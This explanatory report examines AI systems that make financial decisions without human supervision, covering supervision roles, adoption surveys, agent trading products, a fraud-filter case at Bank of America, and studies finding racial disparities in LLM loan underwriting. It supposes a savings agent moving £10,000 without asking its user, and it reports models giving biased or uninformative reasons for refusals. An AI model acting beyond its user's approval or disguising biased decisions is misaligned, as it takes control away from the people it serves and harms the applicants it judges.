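# AI financial decisions without human supervision: effects on user autonomy and privacy

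## What does it mean for AI to make financial decisions without human supervision?

Banks, lenders and insurers use software to decide who gets a loan, what a policy costs and when to freeze an account. More recently, customers have begun to let artificial intelligence (AI) read their accounts, recommend products and in some cases spend their money. Either kind of software works without human supervision when no person can understand, approve, stop or reverse what it does. Supervision can be partial, since a person may be able to reverse a decision they had no chance to approve.

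Two imaginary cases illustrate financial decisions made by AI without human supervision. In the first, a woman applies for a loan on a lender's website. Software scores her application below the lender's cut-off, and she receives a refusal within seconds. No employee has opened the file. In the second, a man has told an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, to keep his savings wherever they earn the most. Overnight, the agent finds a better rate, opens an account at another bank and moves £10,000 there without asking him. He learns of it from a notification in the morning.

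The lender's software is a firm-side system, meaning one that a financial firm uses to make decisions about its customers. The lender chose its goal, and the applicant had no say in how it works and may not know it exists. The savings program is a consumer-side agent, which acts for the customer whether he got it from a technology company, a start-up or his own bank. When something goes wrong, the applicant needs a reason for the refusal and a way to contest it, while the saver, who gave the instruction himself, needs to establish whether the transfer was what he had asked for.

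Refusals like hers are routine. In its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, listed the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision with a serious effect on a person. (A new Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).) The US lending platform Upstart says more than 90% of its loans are fully automated, a figure that doesn't include refusals.

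The man's case is harder to find in practice. In October, PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported that JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab had all said in a single week that outside agents could not move customers' money, although authorised connections could still read balances. Two US investment platforms, Robinhood and Public, do let customers connect their own agents and have them trade by set criteria, according to Mills (2026) in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. Robinhood also lets a customer's agent spend on a credit card.

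### The software and the records it reads

A scoring model turns facts about a person into a number. The lender trains the model on records of past borrowers, so that it learns which facts went along with repayment and which with default. The model then uses a new applicant's income, debts and payment history to estimate how likely she is to repay. The lender sets a cut-off, and other software uses it to turn the number into an approval or a rejection.

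A process can run automatically without a machine making a decision. The ICO gives the example of a business that decides in advance which payment cards it takes. The till accepts or rejects each card, but a person made the decision, because nothing in the process evaluates the customer. By the same reasoning, a standing order that moves £100 into savings every month is not an AI decision, even though nobody supervises it.

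A large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, uses patterns in a vast body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. This lets it summarise a contract, answer a question or draft a plan, but by itself it only produces text. Developers make an agent by connecting the model to other software. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together four UK regulators, lists three capabilities: planning, the use of tools such as a browser or a payment service, and a memory of earlier steps. The savings agent chooses its own steps to reach the goal the man gave it. It reads a balance, searches for rates, compares terms, fills in a form, sends the payment and checks that the money has arrived, and the result of each step shapes the next. Vendors also sell older, rule-based workflows as "agentic", which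 Mills thinks is making the word meaningless.

This technology arrived in stages. Early credit scoring followed rules written by people, which added points for a steady job and subtracted them for a missed payment. Machine learning replaced the written rules with patterns drawn from past cases. ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) mentions one common form, the decision tree, which applies a branching series of tests to the applicant's data. Many of these systems did one well-defined job and behaved predictably once in use. General-purpose models could do many jobs, including some their makers had not designed them for. Agents then gave the models tools and permissions. Mills cites measurements by the research organisation METR, in which the length of software task that leading models could finish alone rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Those figures assume a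 success rate of about 50%, which is too low for a system that transfers savings, but the increase explains why people began to consider delegating whole tasks.

Both kinds of system use customer records. A bank's record typically holds the customer's identity details (name, address, date of birth, documents), account balances, transactions, and history of contacts with the firm, such as calls, complaints and requests for help. It may also hold inferences, which are new personal information that the firm's software has derived and the customer never supplied. For example, the ICO describes an insurer whose system labels drivers "safe" or "unsafe" based on their social media posts and uses the resulting score to set their premiums.

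A consumer-side agent needs access to these records. The authorised route is open banking, in which the customer gives permission at the bank, and the bank then shares account data with another company or lets that company start a payment. The permission covers a stated purpose and period, and the customer can withdraw it. The cruder alternative is credential sharing, in which the customer gives another party a username and password, and that party logs in as the customer. But open banking suits the savings agent badly because, as Mills points out, its consent model requires a human to click "approve" and cannot accommodate an agent that acts over days or weeks.

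### Five roles for the person

How much supervision remains depends on what the person still does. Mills distinguishes five roles for the person: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The roles come from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which covers AI agents in general and bases its levels on the user's part in the work. Engineers graded automation long before that, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment.

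Suppose a customer has £10,000 in an account that pays 1% and wants something better.

As an operator, the user does the work and uses the software as a tool. She asks it what a notice period is or has it summarise an account's terms, then chooses a bank and moves the money herself.

As a collaborator, she shares the work with the software. It draws up a list of accounts, she removes those that lock the money away, and it searches again. She can take over any part of the task at any point.

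As a consultant, she answers the software's questions. It builds a complete switching plan and asks whether she prefers instant access or a higher rate. In the version that Feng and colleagues describe, she may no longer be able to edit the plan directly and can only ask for changes.

When she acts as an approver, the agent chooses the account, completes the application and asks her to authorise the transfer of £10,000. She can refuse, but she won't see the accounts the agent didn't choose unless she looks for them.

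A user acting as an observer set the agent's terms months ago: keep £2,000 accessible, use only banks with deposit protection, and switch when the gain exceeds half a percentage point. The agent moves her money whenever those conditions are met and keeps a log for her to read.

When the user moves from approver to observer in the last step, she no longer consents to each transfer but to a whole class of transfers, most of which she cannot foresee. For this reason, Mills places the deeper problems of consent, accountability and redress at this step, and does not expect every financial service to reach it. The two versions of the scheme also give the observer different powers. In Feng and colleagues' version, she can only read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. In Mills's version, she sets boundaries beforehand, which is closer to how a savings product would work.

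Other schemes apply the same terms to the AI. In the DRCF's five levels, an "operator" is software that handles a whole workflow once someone has authorised it, which is nearly the opposite of Mills's operator. Similarly, one of the scales compared in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses "consultant" for the AI.

The roles also apply to employees inside firms. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) uses a shorter scale for lending, with four levels: the software retrieves an applicant's credit data, recommends terms, issues terms that a person has approved, or approves, denies and prices the loan by itself. The applicant has no place on this scale because the roles belong to whoever uses the software, in this case the lender. When a loan officer moves from operator to observer, the officer gives up some control, but the applicant never had any and must rely on the officer's diligence or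 the law for protection.

### How supervision disappears

A decision is most plainly unsupervised when no person takes part in it. Nobody looked at the woman's application before the refusal went out. People built the system and chose the cut-off, but they were thinking about applicants in general, so the ICO does not count design work as involvement in a decision. It does not count data entry either. Occasional spot checks are also not enough, because nobody checks the decisions outside the sample.

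A person may also be present but unable to check anything. A loan officer who sees only a score and the word "decline", with forty more files waiting, has the power to overrule the software but no basis for doing so. Mills attributes weak oversight to reviewers having too much to do, lacking the right information, or relying too readily on the model's output. Customers who approve an agent's actions face similar problems. Feng and colleagues warn that approvers who lose interest will rubber-stamp whatever appears. They add that even attentive customers depend on the agent to identify which actions are important enough to need their approval. If it misses one, the customer is never asked. The legal test of human involvement depends on whether the reviewer could really have changed the outcome, and ICO (2026), in a draft impact assessment, found evidence that organisations apply the idea inconsistently.

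In other cases, a person reviews the decision only after it takes effect. The ICO describes a bank whose system decides in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and a human reviews the case only if the customer challenges the outcome. A late review helps more when the effects of the decision can still be undone. A bank can unfreeze an account in a minute, but it cannot undo the rent payment that bounced in the meantime. The man with the savings agent can move his £10,000 back if the new account allows withdrawals, but otherwise he has to wait. Mills expects firms to automate most where actions are routine and easy to reverse, which is sensible provided that someone notices the mistake.

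Late review can also fail because the model has changed since the decision. In an experiment on credit data from the scoring company FICO, Han found that a routine model update shifted one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the lender's threshold. An auditor who had only the updated model could not reproduce the original refusal, and the updated model's explanation did not account for it. This was a single applicant close to the threshold, and a lender could avoid this failure by storing its old models. But many agents run on models that an outside provider hosts and changes on its own schedule. Han argues that keeping the same version of such a model does not preserve everything else that shaped the decision.

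### Two meanings of autonomy

Writers on AI agents usually use "autonomy" to mean system autonomy, which is how much a system does without asking a person. Feng and colleagues treat it as a choice that designers make, separate from how capable the system is and how many tools it has. A program that can use only a calculator but runs all day unattended has more autonomy than a far more capable agent that must consult its user before each action. The American banks made a choice of this sort in their October 2026 policy, which allowed an agent to read a balance but not make a transfer, although it was able to do both.

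User autonomy is a person's capacity to direct their own financial life by their own values. It does not necessarily fall when system autonomy rises. A saver who refuses to bank with a company that finances coal may direct her money better through an agent that reliably keeps to that limit than she did when inertia kept her from moving it. Another saver can approve every transfer by hand and still have very little control, because the agent's supplier always arranges the shortlist of three he chooses from. The link between system autonomy and user autonomy is even weaker for a loan applicant, to whom it may make no difference whether a machine or a hurried employee refused the loan. It would help her to learn the reason and to have someone with the power to change the decision listen to her reply.

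## How many financial decisions have people and firms handed to AI?

Nobody appears to have counted the financial decisions that software now makes alone. The closest evidence comes from surveys of firms and consumers and from one large collection of chatbot conversations. Most financial firms use AI in some form and about half have at least tried agents, but few let agents take important actions unsupervised. Consumers mostly want information and advice from AI. In late 2025 almost none asked a chatbot to move money, although products that can spend or trade for them have spread quickly since.

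### Firms

The industry figures Mills quotes come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which found that 81% of firms were adopting AI at some level and 40% had reached an advanced stage. The centre surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026 and asked each to place itself on a five-step scale. The 81% combines the top three steps, and about half of it comes from the 41% of firms that were only piloting AI. Another 26% were extending it across the business, and 14% described it as transforming their strategy.

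These figures cover every kind of AI, and the most common uses were internal. About 79% of firms were at least piloting it to automate internal processes, and 75% to write software. Fewer did so for fraud detection (57%) or modelling credit risk (54%), which bear directly on whether a customer keeps access to an account or gets a loan. A firm counts towards the 54% whether its model refuses applicants by itself or passes a score to a loan officer, so the figure doesn't show how many lenders let software decide.

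The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance counted a system as an agent only if it plans and revises its own steps towards a goal. By that definition, 29% of firms were piloting agents and 23% had moved beyond pilots. News reports tend to quote the total, 52%. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), the university's own summary, describes the 52% as "experimenting", which is about right. A separate survey by the chipmaker NVIDIA, which the centre cites, found that 21% of financial institutions had agents in production, close to the centre's 23%.

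The Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services 2026* (2026) reports a higher figure, with 62% of respondents saying their organisation used AI agents. The Alliance, a non-profit security body, collected 340 responses between January and March 2026. Firms may have adopted more agents in the weeks between the two surveys, but differences in method could explain the whole gap. The Alliance's definition of "agent" includes simple single-task bots, which the Cambridge definition would exclude.

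The two surveys also reached different people. More than a third of the Cambridge firms had fewer than 50 employees. The Alliance recruited individual professionals in cloud computing, security, compliance and risk, 29% of whom worked for organisations with more than 10,000 employees. Some worked for cloud providers or regulators rather than financial firms. Size matters because a large bank has more departments in which somebody might be using an agent, and in the Cambridge data larger firms were more likely to have one (57% against 47%). Both surveys relied on volunteers, who are probably more interested in AI than people who didn't respond. Anjuna, which sells software that controls what AI agents can do, commissioned the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, according to the survey report, *Financial Services Industry Shifts from AI Adoption to Governance* (2026).

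Among organisations in the Alliance's survey that had agents, 7% allowed them no autonomy, 55% had them work under active human oversight, 33% let them act alone in low-risk situations within set limits, and 5% let them act alone on critical matters. The last group is about 3% of all respondents, or roughly ten people, so the survey can show that such organisations exist but not much about how common they are.

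Among organisations with agents, 22% used them in credit underwriting and risk analysis, compared with 63% in customer service. An underwriting agent might just gather documents for a loan officer.

Mills also concludes that most agents in finance have a limited scope and work under human oversight. He cites a November 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, but by his own account agents barely featured in such surveys at the time. The Alliance's more recent figures support the same conclusion, but both sources rely on what firms report about themselves. A firm that reports "active human oversight" may have a careful reviewer or an overloaded loan officer with forty files waiting. Traditional financial institutions seem uneasy about losing human oversight. In the Cambridge survey, 60% of them named it as a leading risk, compared with 42% of regulators.

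None of these percentages measures the share of financial decisions that AI makes. A survey counts a bank whose only agent writes code the same as a lender like Upstart, which automates nearly all its loans. Conventional scoring models probably still make far more decisions about customers than agents do, and the figures for agents exclude those models.

### What consumers say they would accept

The research company Yonder Consulting surveyed 5,026 UK adults for the Mills Review in late April 2026, asking whether they would use several services that might soon exist. Of those surveyed, 36% said they would use AI that assisted them, for example with recommendations, 30% AI that acted with their permission, and 20% AI that acted by itself within goals they had set. All of them held a current or savings account, as 98% of UK adults do, and quotas for age, internet ability and income-related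 characteristics such as housing tenure kept the sample close to the population.

Under the five roles, the second group would be approvers and the third would be observers. The same person could accept all three services, so the percentages can't be added together. Willingness falls by six percentage points when the AI begins to act, and by another ten when it acts without asking first. Existing AI users were more open to the last step, at 28%.

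Actual use was lower and more cautious. Among people who managed their finances in any way, 16% already used AI to help, mainly to explain, summarise and compare. They used it most for difficult matters such as reviewing investments (20%) and managing debt (17%), and least for bills and subscriptions (7%). Mills expects firms to automate in nearly the reverse order, starting with routine tasks that are easy to undo. People seem to want help with decisions they find hard, which are often the ones where a mistake costs most.

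Consumers were also reluctant to share the data an agent would need. Only 13% would give AI real-time access to their banking and financial data, although the figure was 36% among those who already used AI for their finances. An agent that keeps savings at the best rate has to see the balance continuously, so at least a third of the 20% who would use AI that acts by itself would apparently refuse it the access it needs. Some may have imagined an agent that needs less data, or answered the two questions without connecting them.

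The most common worry was misuse of personal and financial data (68%), followed by a lack of protection if something went wrong (67%) and the concentration of power in large firms (65%). People most often said that clear protections would make them more willing, though only 32% chose this, and 24% said nothing would persuade them. Only 40% knew that they would have no formal recourse if financial advice from a general-purpose AI service turned out badly. Some people may therefore have said they were willing because they wrongly believed they would have recourse.

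Regulators also ran eight focus groups in London and Leeds in March 2026, and participants expressed a similar preference. They generally welcomed suggestions but wanted to make the choice themselves.

### What people ask chatbots to do

Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues (2026), in *From Information to Delegation*, studied behaviour rather than answers to a survey about an imaginary product, which respondents do not have to trust with any money. They obtained the ChatGPT and Gemini histories of 2,499 people in the United States and 3,805 in India for August to October 2025, about 1.53 million prompts in all. They split long sessions into single-topic conversations, trained one model to identify those about financial services, and trained another to label what the user wanted.

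Each label belonged to one of three levels of authority. At the first level, the user wants information from the AI, such as an explanation of compound interest. At the second, the AI helps shape a decision, for example by comparing two mortgages. At the third, the user wants the AI to carry out a transaction or set up a recurring rule. One conversation could have several labels.

Half of the American users and 44% of the Indian users had at least one conversation about financial services in the three months. The level of authority they gave the AI was much the same in both countries:

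| Level of authority | Share of US financial conversations | Share of Indian financial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | 63.5% | 72.1% |
| Shape | 58.6% | 49.7% |
| Act | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Based on the size of the collection, the bottom row represents about 45 American conversations and a dozen Indian ones. Nearly all were specific instructions about budgeting and tracking. Requests that left the AI some choice in a transaction, such as "Find the best savings account and move my money", rounded to 0.0% in both countries, so the man with the savings agent would have been very unusual in this data.

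The large numbers in the middle row matter more for most consumers. About one user in five asked the AI for the best product or strategy for them, often an investment. A person who follows such a recommendation still makes the decision, at least formally, but may have considered only the options the chatbot offered. Bilal and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should consider how much AI shapes financial decisions as well as whether it executes them.

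People probably did rarely ask AI to act during that period, but the exact percentages are not very reliable. Participants volunteered to share their histories for pay, and people with the most sensitive financial conversations may have declined. The participants were also mostly young, with 58% of the Americans and 89% of the Indians aged 18 to 34, and more than three-quarters of the Indians were men.

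Real requests to act were so scarce that the researchers trained the labelling model mostly on examples written by another AI model. These synthetic examples made up between 82% and 96% of the training data in the three "act" categories. If real users phrase such requests differently, the labelling model could miss some of them. With only a few dozen cases, even a few errors in either direction would change the result. The researchers tested the model on a tenth of the same partly synthetic collection, so the test gives only limited evidence of how well it labels real requests.

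Chat histories also omit decisions that people delegate to other software. A customer whose investment app rebalances a portfolio automatically, for example, has delegated a decision without using ChatGPT or Gemini. People also seldom ask software to do something they believe it cannot do. In autumn 2025 few users had connected a chatbot to an account it could pay from, so the 0.3% partly reflects what chatbots were able to do for them.

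This makes it hard to compare the 0.3% with the 20% of UK adults who would use AI that acts by itself. The 0.3% is a share of conversations with 2025 chatbots in two other countries, while the 20% is a share of people imagining a service that works as described. In both sources, people want information and advice from AI more than they want it to act.

### The products of 2026

Payment networks were the first to make agent payments widely available, but that does not mean many people use them. Mastercard had extended its Agent Pay service to all US cardholders by the 2025 holiday season, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Visa and its partners had completed only hundreds of agent-initiated transactions by that December. Still, 85% of the professionals in the Alliance's survey expected consumers to eventually use agents that make payments without the consumer being involved at the time.

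General-purpose agents have since reached a mass market. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with its rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That shows a large audience for personal agents, but a person can use one to sort email without giving it access to their money. The large American banks also limit what these products can do by refusing to let outside agents move money.

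Robinhood's trading platform, which opened to customers' own agents in May, has the clearest usage figures for a purely financial product. Robinhood (2026) reported that by 29 September, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents to trade from, and agents were using the platform's tools almost 30 million times a day, or around 200 times per account. Most of these uses are probably requests for prices and other data, since the tools include dozens of sources of market information. The figures don't show how many trades agents made, and some of the accounts may hold no money.

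Connecting an outside agent takes some technical skill. In September, Robinhood announced a version built into its own app. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reported that it would be available to millions of users, with a choice of OpenAI or Anthropic models. The agent can use only money the customer puts in a separate account. Customers approve each order by default but can turn approval off at any time (PYMNTS, *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off*, 2026). Turning it off changes the customer's role from approver to observer, the step at which support fell from 30% to 20% in the UK survey. The share of customers who turn approval off would be better evidence of delegation than the number of accounts.

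Robinhood also plans a feature called Loops, which would let a customer give an agent a standing instruction, such as to check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold. A Loop could place hundreds of trades from one request, but it would appear as a single conversation in a study like that of Bilal and colleagues.

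## Why can automated decisions about customers miss social context and moral values?

Automated decisions can fail customers in two ways. The system may lack a fact that would have changed its prediction, such as why somebody missed a payment. Or it may predict correctly but serve a goal that gives no weight to what happens to the customer. Better information can fix the first failure but not the second, because data cannot determine how much the customer's losses should count.

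### From a record to a refusal

Before a scoring model can use an applicant's records, software has to turn them into numbers and categories, called features, such as "payments missed in the past 12 months: 2". The model uses these features to predict a probability of default, and the software compares that probability with the lender's threshold before it approves or refuses the application or sets a price.

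Most of the context disappears when a customer's records are converted into features, the variables a model uses. A funeral, a job loss and a forgotten direct debit can all be recorded as two missed payments, and they can't be told apart later in the process. Features have to take the same form for every applicant because the model learns by comparing large numbers of past cases. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent financial system*, note that early machine learning relied on large quantities of structured and labelled data, meaning tables with known outcomes. Such a table can easily include a missed payment, but usually not the reason for it.

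*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a sample loan refusal. A model put one applicant's credit risk at 70%, above the threshold of 25%. The length of the loan counted most heavily against the applicant, while credit history counted in their favour. A language model then turned these results into a polite letter. The letter matches the scoring model's output, but it doesn't include the applicant's reason for wanting so long to repay, because no feature recorded it.

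Lenders reject some applicants without scoring them. ABA Banking Journal's *AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) reports that Earnest, a US student-loan company, used a three-stage process in which "knockout rules" rejected some people early. A knockout rule ends an application regardless of what else is in the file.

### The cost of a missing fact

Suppose a lender gains £100 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses £600 on one that defaults. If the probability of default is *p*, the lender's expected profit is 100(1 − *p*) − 600*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 100/700, or about 14%. The lender therefore sets its threshold there.

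Suppose a woman who missed two payments in the month her father died applies for a loan. The model estimates a 20% chance that she will default. At that risk the lender expects to lose £40, so the software refuses her. But if people with her record who missed payments because of a bereavement default only 8% of the time, a lender that knew the cause would expect to make £44 by approving her.

The 20% default risk may still be accurate as an average for people with her features. But that group includes both people who had one terrible month and people who are running out of money, and the average doesn't describe the risk for either kind of person.

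Models trained on real loans also leave much of the variation in repayment unexplained. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a US online platform that approves and prices loans with no human intervention. The platform withheld its risk scores, so the researchers trained their own model on the same variables. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, their model assigned the higher risk to the defaulter about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. The platform had already rejected the applicants it rated riskiest, which makes the remaining borrowers harder to rank. Repayment also depends partly on events after the application, such as losing a job the following year.

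Lenders to very small businesses often send a loan officer to visit the borrower and collect context that a credit file omits. The officer then writes an assessment for the underwriter, who decides on the loan. Some of the notes in *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* (2026) contain clearly relevant facts, such as that a borrower repaid three earlier loans on time. Others praise a borrower's gracious manner or good relations with the neighbours. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2025) reproduces a similar note about a borrower who got on well with peers, cooperated with the officer and supplied valid documents. That borrower defaulted. One case proves little, but an officer can easily mistake a pleasant meeting for evidence that the borrower will repay.

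### What a perfect prediction leaves out

Suppose a lender knows every applicant's true probability of default. A man with a 10% risk applies, and the software approves him because the lender expects to make £30 on the loan. The calculation includes the £600 the lender would lose if he defaulted, but not the harm default could do to him, such as visits from debt collectors or the loss of his home.

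An automated system that refuses loans based only on the risk of default ignores why applicants need the money. If 20% is too high a risk, it refuses two people with that risk, even if one wants a bigger television and the other needs to repair the car she drives to work.

A lender could include the borrower's gains and losses in its calculation. Let *B* be the value to the borrower of a loan that they manage to repay, and *H* the hardship they suffer if they default, both in pounds. Lending then does more good than harm when *p* is below (100 + *B*) / (700 + *B* + *H*). If *H* is £300 and *B* is zero, the threshold falls from 14% to 10%, and the lender should turn away applicants between those two figures whom it would have approved before. If the loan is also worth £200 to the borrower, the threshold rises to 25%. The woman with the car would then get her loan, although the lender would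 expect to lose £40 on it.

Concern for customers can therefore justify either more lending or less. Repayment records contain neither *B* nor *H*, so someone has to choose their values and decide who bears the £40. These are moral choices, and a lender that leaves out *B* and *H* in effect sets both to zero.

A pricing model trained only to maximise revenue may learn to charge more to people who are too stressed or hurried to shop around. Mills warns that AI could make prices more individual and opaque, and could exploit customers' vulnerabilities. The law sets some limits. Coots and colleagues explain that US courts accept differences in creditworthiness as a reason for unequal loan prices between protected groups, but not differences in what borrowers are willing to pay.

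### Fraud filters and frozen accounts

Fraud detection raises the same two problems, and the numbers are worse because fraud is rare. Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, 1,000 of them fraudulent. Its detector catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags only 1% of the legitimate payments.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
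| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 8% of the flagged payments are fraudulent. The other 9,990 are legitimate, because the detector wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 legitimate payments. Even if it wrongly flagged just 0.1% of them, it would flag 999 legitimate payments alongside the 900 frauds.

Whether this matters depends on what the bank does next. Texting the customer to confirm a payment causes little trouble, so an 8% chance of fraud easily justifies it. An automatic freeze, however, can stop someone's wages arriving and their rent going out. Fraud losses appear in the bank's own accounts, but a mistaken freeze mostly harms the customer, so a bank that counts only its own losses will freeze too many accounts.

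The *Consent Order* (2022) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, documents such a failure at Bank of America, which ran prepaid cards for unemployment benefits in 12 states during the pandemic. When cardholders reported stolen money, bank staff used to investigate, for example, by comparing the location of the transaction with the customer's home, looking at cash-machine footage or contacting the customer. After claims surged in the summer of 2020, the bank replaced those steps that September with an automated filter that rejected any claim meeting one of three indicators. In most cases the bank also froze the account, so people who had reported a theft lost access to their remaining money.

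The filter was wrong about tens of thousands of cardholders in California alone. People went weeks or months without their benefits, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or the repossession of a car. In an internal presentation that September, the bank acknowledged that establishing fraud would take a detailed review of each account, which it considered unmanageable at that volume.

Getting an account unfrozen was also difficult. Until March 2021, the bank generally sent Californians to prove their identity to the state's employment department, which in August 2020 was resolving only 1% of incoming calls. The main exception was for customers whose complaints reached the bank's executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media. The bank then switched to a block that customers could lift by verifying their identity with the bank. This made mistakes much easier to undo,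 though the filter kept rejecting claims until June.

Bank of America accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. It had to compensate customers and pay a $100 million penalty, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency fined it another $125 million, according to the CFPB's case summary, *Bank of America, N.A.* The Comptroller's office ended its order in June 2026, as Hill (2026) reported in *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*. Much of the harm came from the bank treating a flag as proof and giving customers no quick way to respond, although the filter was also a crude set of rules and a modern model would probably have made fewer mistakes.

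Banks had reason to suspect fraud. U.S. Bank, which faced a CFPB case over its own benefit cards, said that extended holds had affected a small portion of cardholders and that it had prevented more than $375 million of fraud, according to the trade publication Banking Dive. The $375 million is the bank's own figure, but fraud on anything like that scale costs taxpayers real money, and a filter that never froze an innocent person's account would miss much of it.

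Long account freezes can also lead to lawsuits when there is no emergency. *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) describes a San Diego precious-metals dealer who is suing Bank of America over about $50,000 that he says has been locked in his business account for 18 months. This is one side of the dispute, and it isn't clear that the freeze was automated.

### Proxies for race and other protected traits

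Errors caused by missing context do the most social damage when they repeatedly affect the same groups of people. US lenders cannot legally use race or gender to decide on a loan, but their models might use a proxy, a permitted fact that is correlated with a forbidden one. For example, an applicant's neighbourhood or college can reveal a lot about their race even if the file doesn't record it.

The Massachusetts attorney general accused the student loan lender Earnest of using such a proxy. One of its models included the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which borrowers from a particular college default. According to the office's announcement, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised in approvals and loan terms. The office also alleged that Earnest had not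 tested its models for unequal effects and had used a knockout rule to reject applicants because of their immigration status. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and stop using the variable and the rule. The case was settled without a trial, so no court ruled on the allegations.

A college's default rate may well help predict repayment, but using it penalizes a careful student for the record of strangers who attended the same college, much as the bereaved woman is penalized for the record of people who missed payments for other reasons. Unlike hers, the student's penalty falls more heavily on some races than on others, because colleges vary in their racial make-up.

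A model that leaves out race can still be less accurate for some groups than for others, sometimes in unexpected ways. Coots and colleagues found that their reconstructed model, which used neither race nor gender, underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. The platform's returns fit this pattern, with loans priced low relative to actual risk for Black borrowers and high for women. It earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 9.1% on loans to women, compared with 8.3% on loans to men.

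One possible explanation is that automated systems lack context. If two people have the same income, but only one has a relative who can lend them money in a bad month, a credit file won't show the difference. The researchers stress that missing context is only one explanation among many.

Adding race and gender to the model could correct the errors, but US law forbids lenders to do this. In a simulation, the change lowered approvals of Black applicants by three percentage points and raised approvals of women by 1.5 points. People who think fairness means ignoring race would object to the change, while those who think it means equal prices for equal risk would welcome it. A more accurate model without race might narrow the conflict, but nobody knows which extra facts it would need. The audit covers only one platform, relies on estimates of race and gender drawn partly from names, and tests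 the prices of loans the platform made but not its refusals.

### Language models as loan officers

A scoring model uses the features its developers give it. A large language model has also learned associations from vast amounts of text, and these can affect a loan decision even though nobody chose them.

In an early test, reported in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) took real US mortgage applications, varied the credit score and the stated race, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for a decision. Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher to get the same approval rate as otherwise identical white applicants.

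An expanded version, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025), put the difference at 52 credit-score points. Both versions reported the same 8.5-percentage-point gap in approval rates for applicants with average credit scores, so the researchers seem to have changed how they converted that gap into credit-score points. The approval gap is the more dependable figure. For applicants with low scores, it was 13.3 percentage points.

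The 2025 version found similar patterns in eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Disparities also appeared when the researchers removed the stated race and signalled it through the applicant's name or city instead. Actual repayment records did not justify these disparities. Black and white borrowers in the researchers' data fell behind on their mortgages at similar rates, but the models charged Black borrowers more when told their race, even after the researchers adjusted for credit quality.

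Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, tested a subtler signal, the applicant's neighbourhood. They copied real applications from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations, changing only the area's minority share and relative income to match a mostly white area with a similar income level in the same metropolitan region. Across 8,373 pairs, three of the four models refused the originals significantly more often than the copies. In the worst case, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York but 34.0% of the copies.

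The models also gave different reasons for refusing the two versions of an application. Both versions had the same ratio of loan to property value, yet three of the models cited inadequate collateral more often for minority neighbourhoods. A model adapted for finance more often cited credit history, although the applications contained none. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, refused both versions at nearly the same rate but gave more reasons to applicants from minority areas, a difference that would not show up in an audit that counted only approvals.

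The two research teams got different results from the easiest remedy, telling the model to be fair. In Bowen and colleagues' experiment, an instruction to "use no bias" eliminated the gap in approvals and cut the gap in interest rates by about 60%. Agarwal and colleagues found erratic effects. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but asking it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. Fairness instructions also made models more likely to cite "other" when refusing applicants from minority areas, a reason that gives those applicants nothing to fix or dispute.

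Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies signalled race. Bowen and colleagues stated the applicant's race when they tested the instruction, so the model had an obvious item to disregard. Agarwal and colleagues also used different models, which were small, freely available and far weaker than the best systems of 2026, and they put the instructions in a format most of these models had not been trained on. Their applications also lacked credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood.

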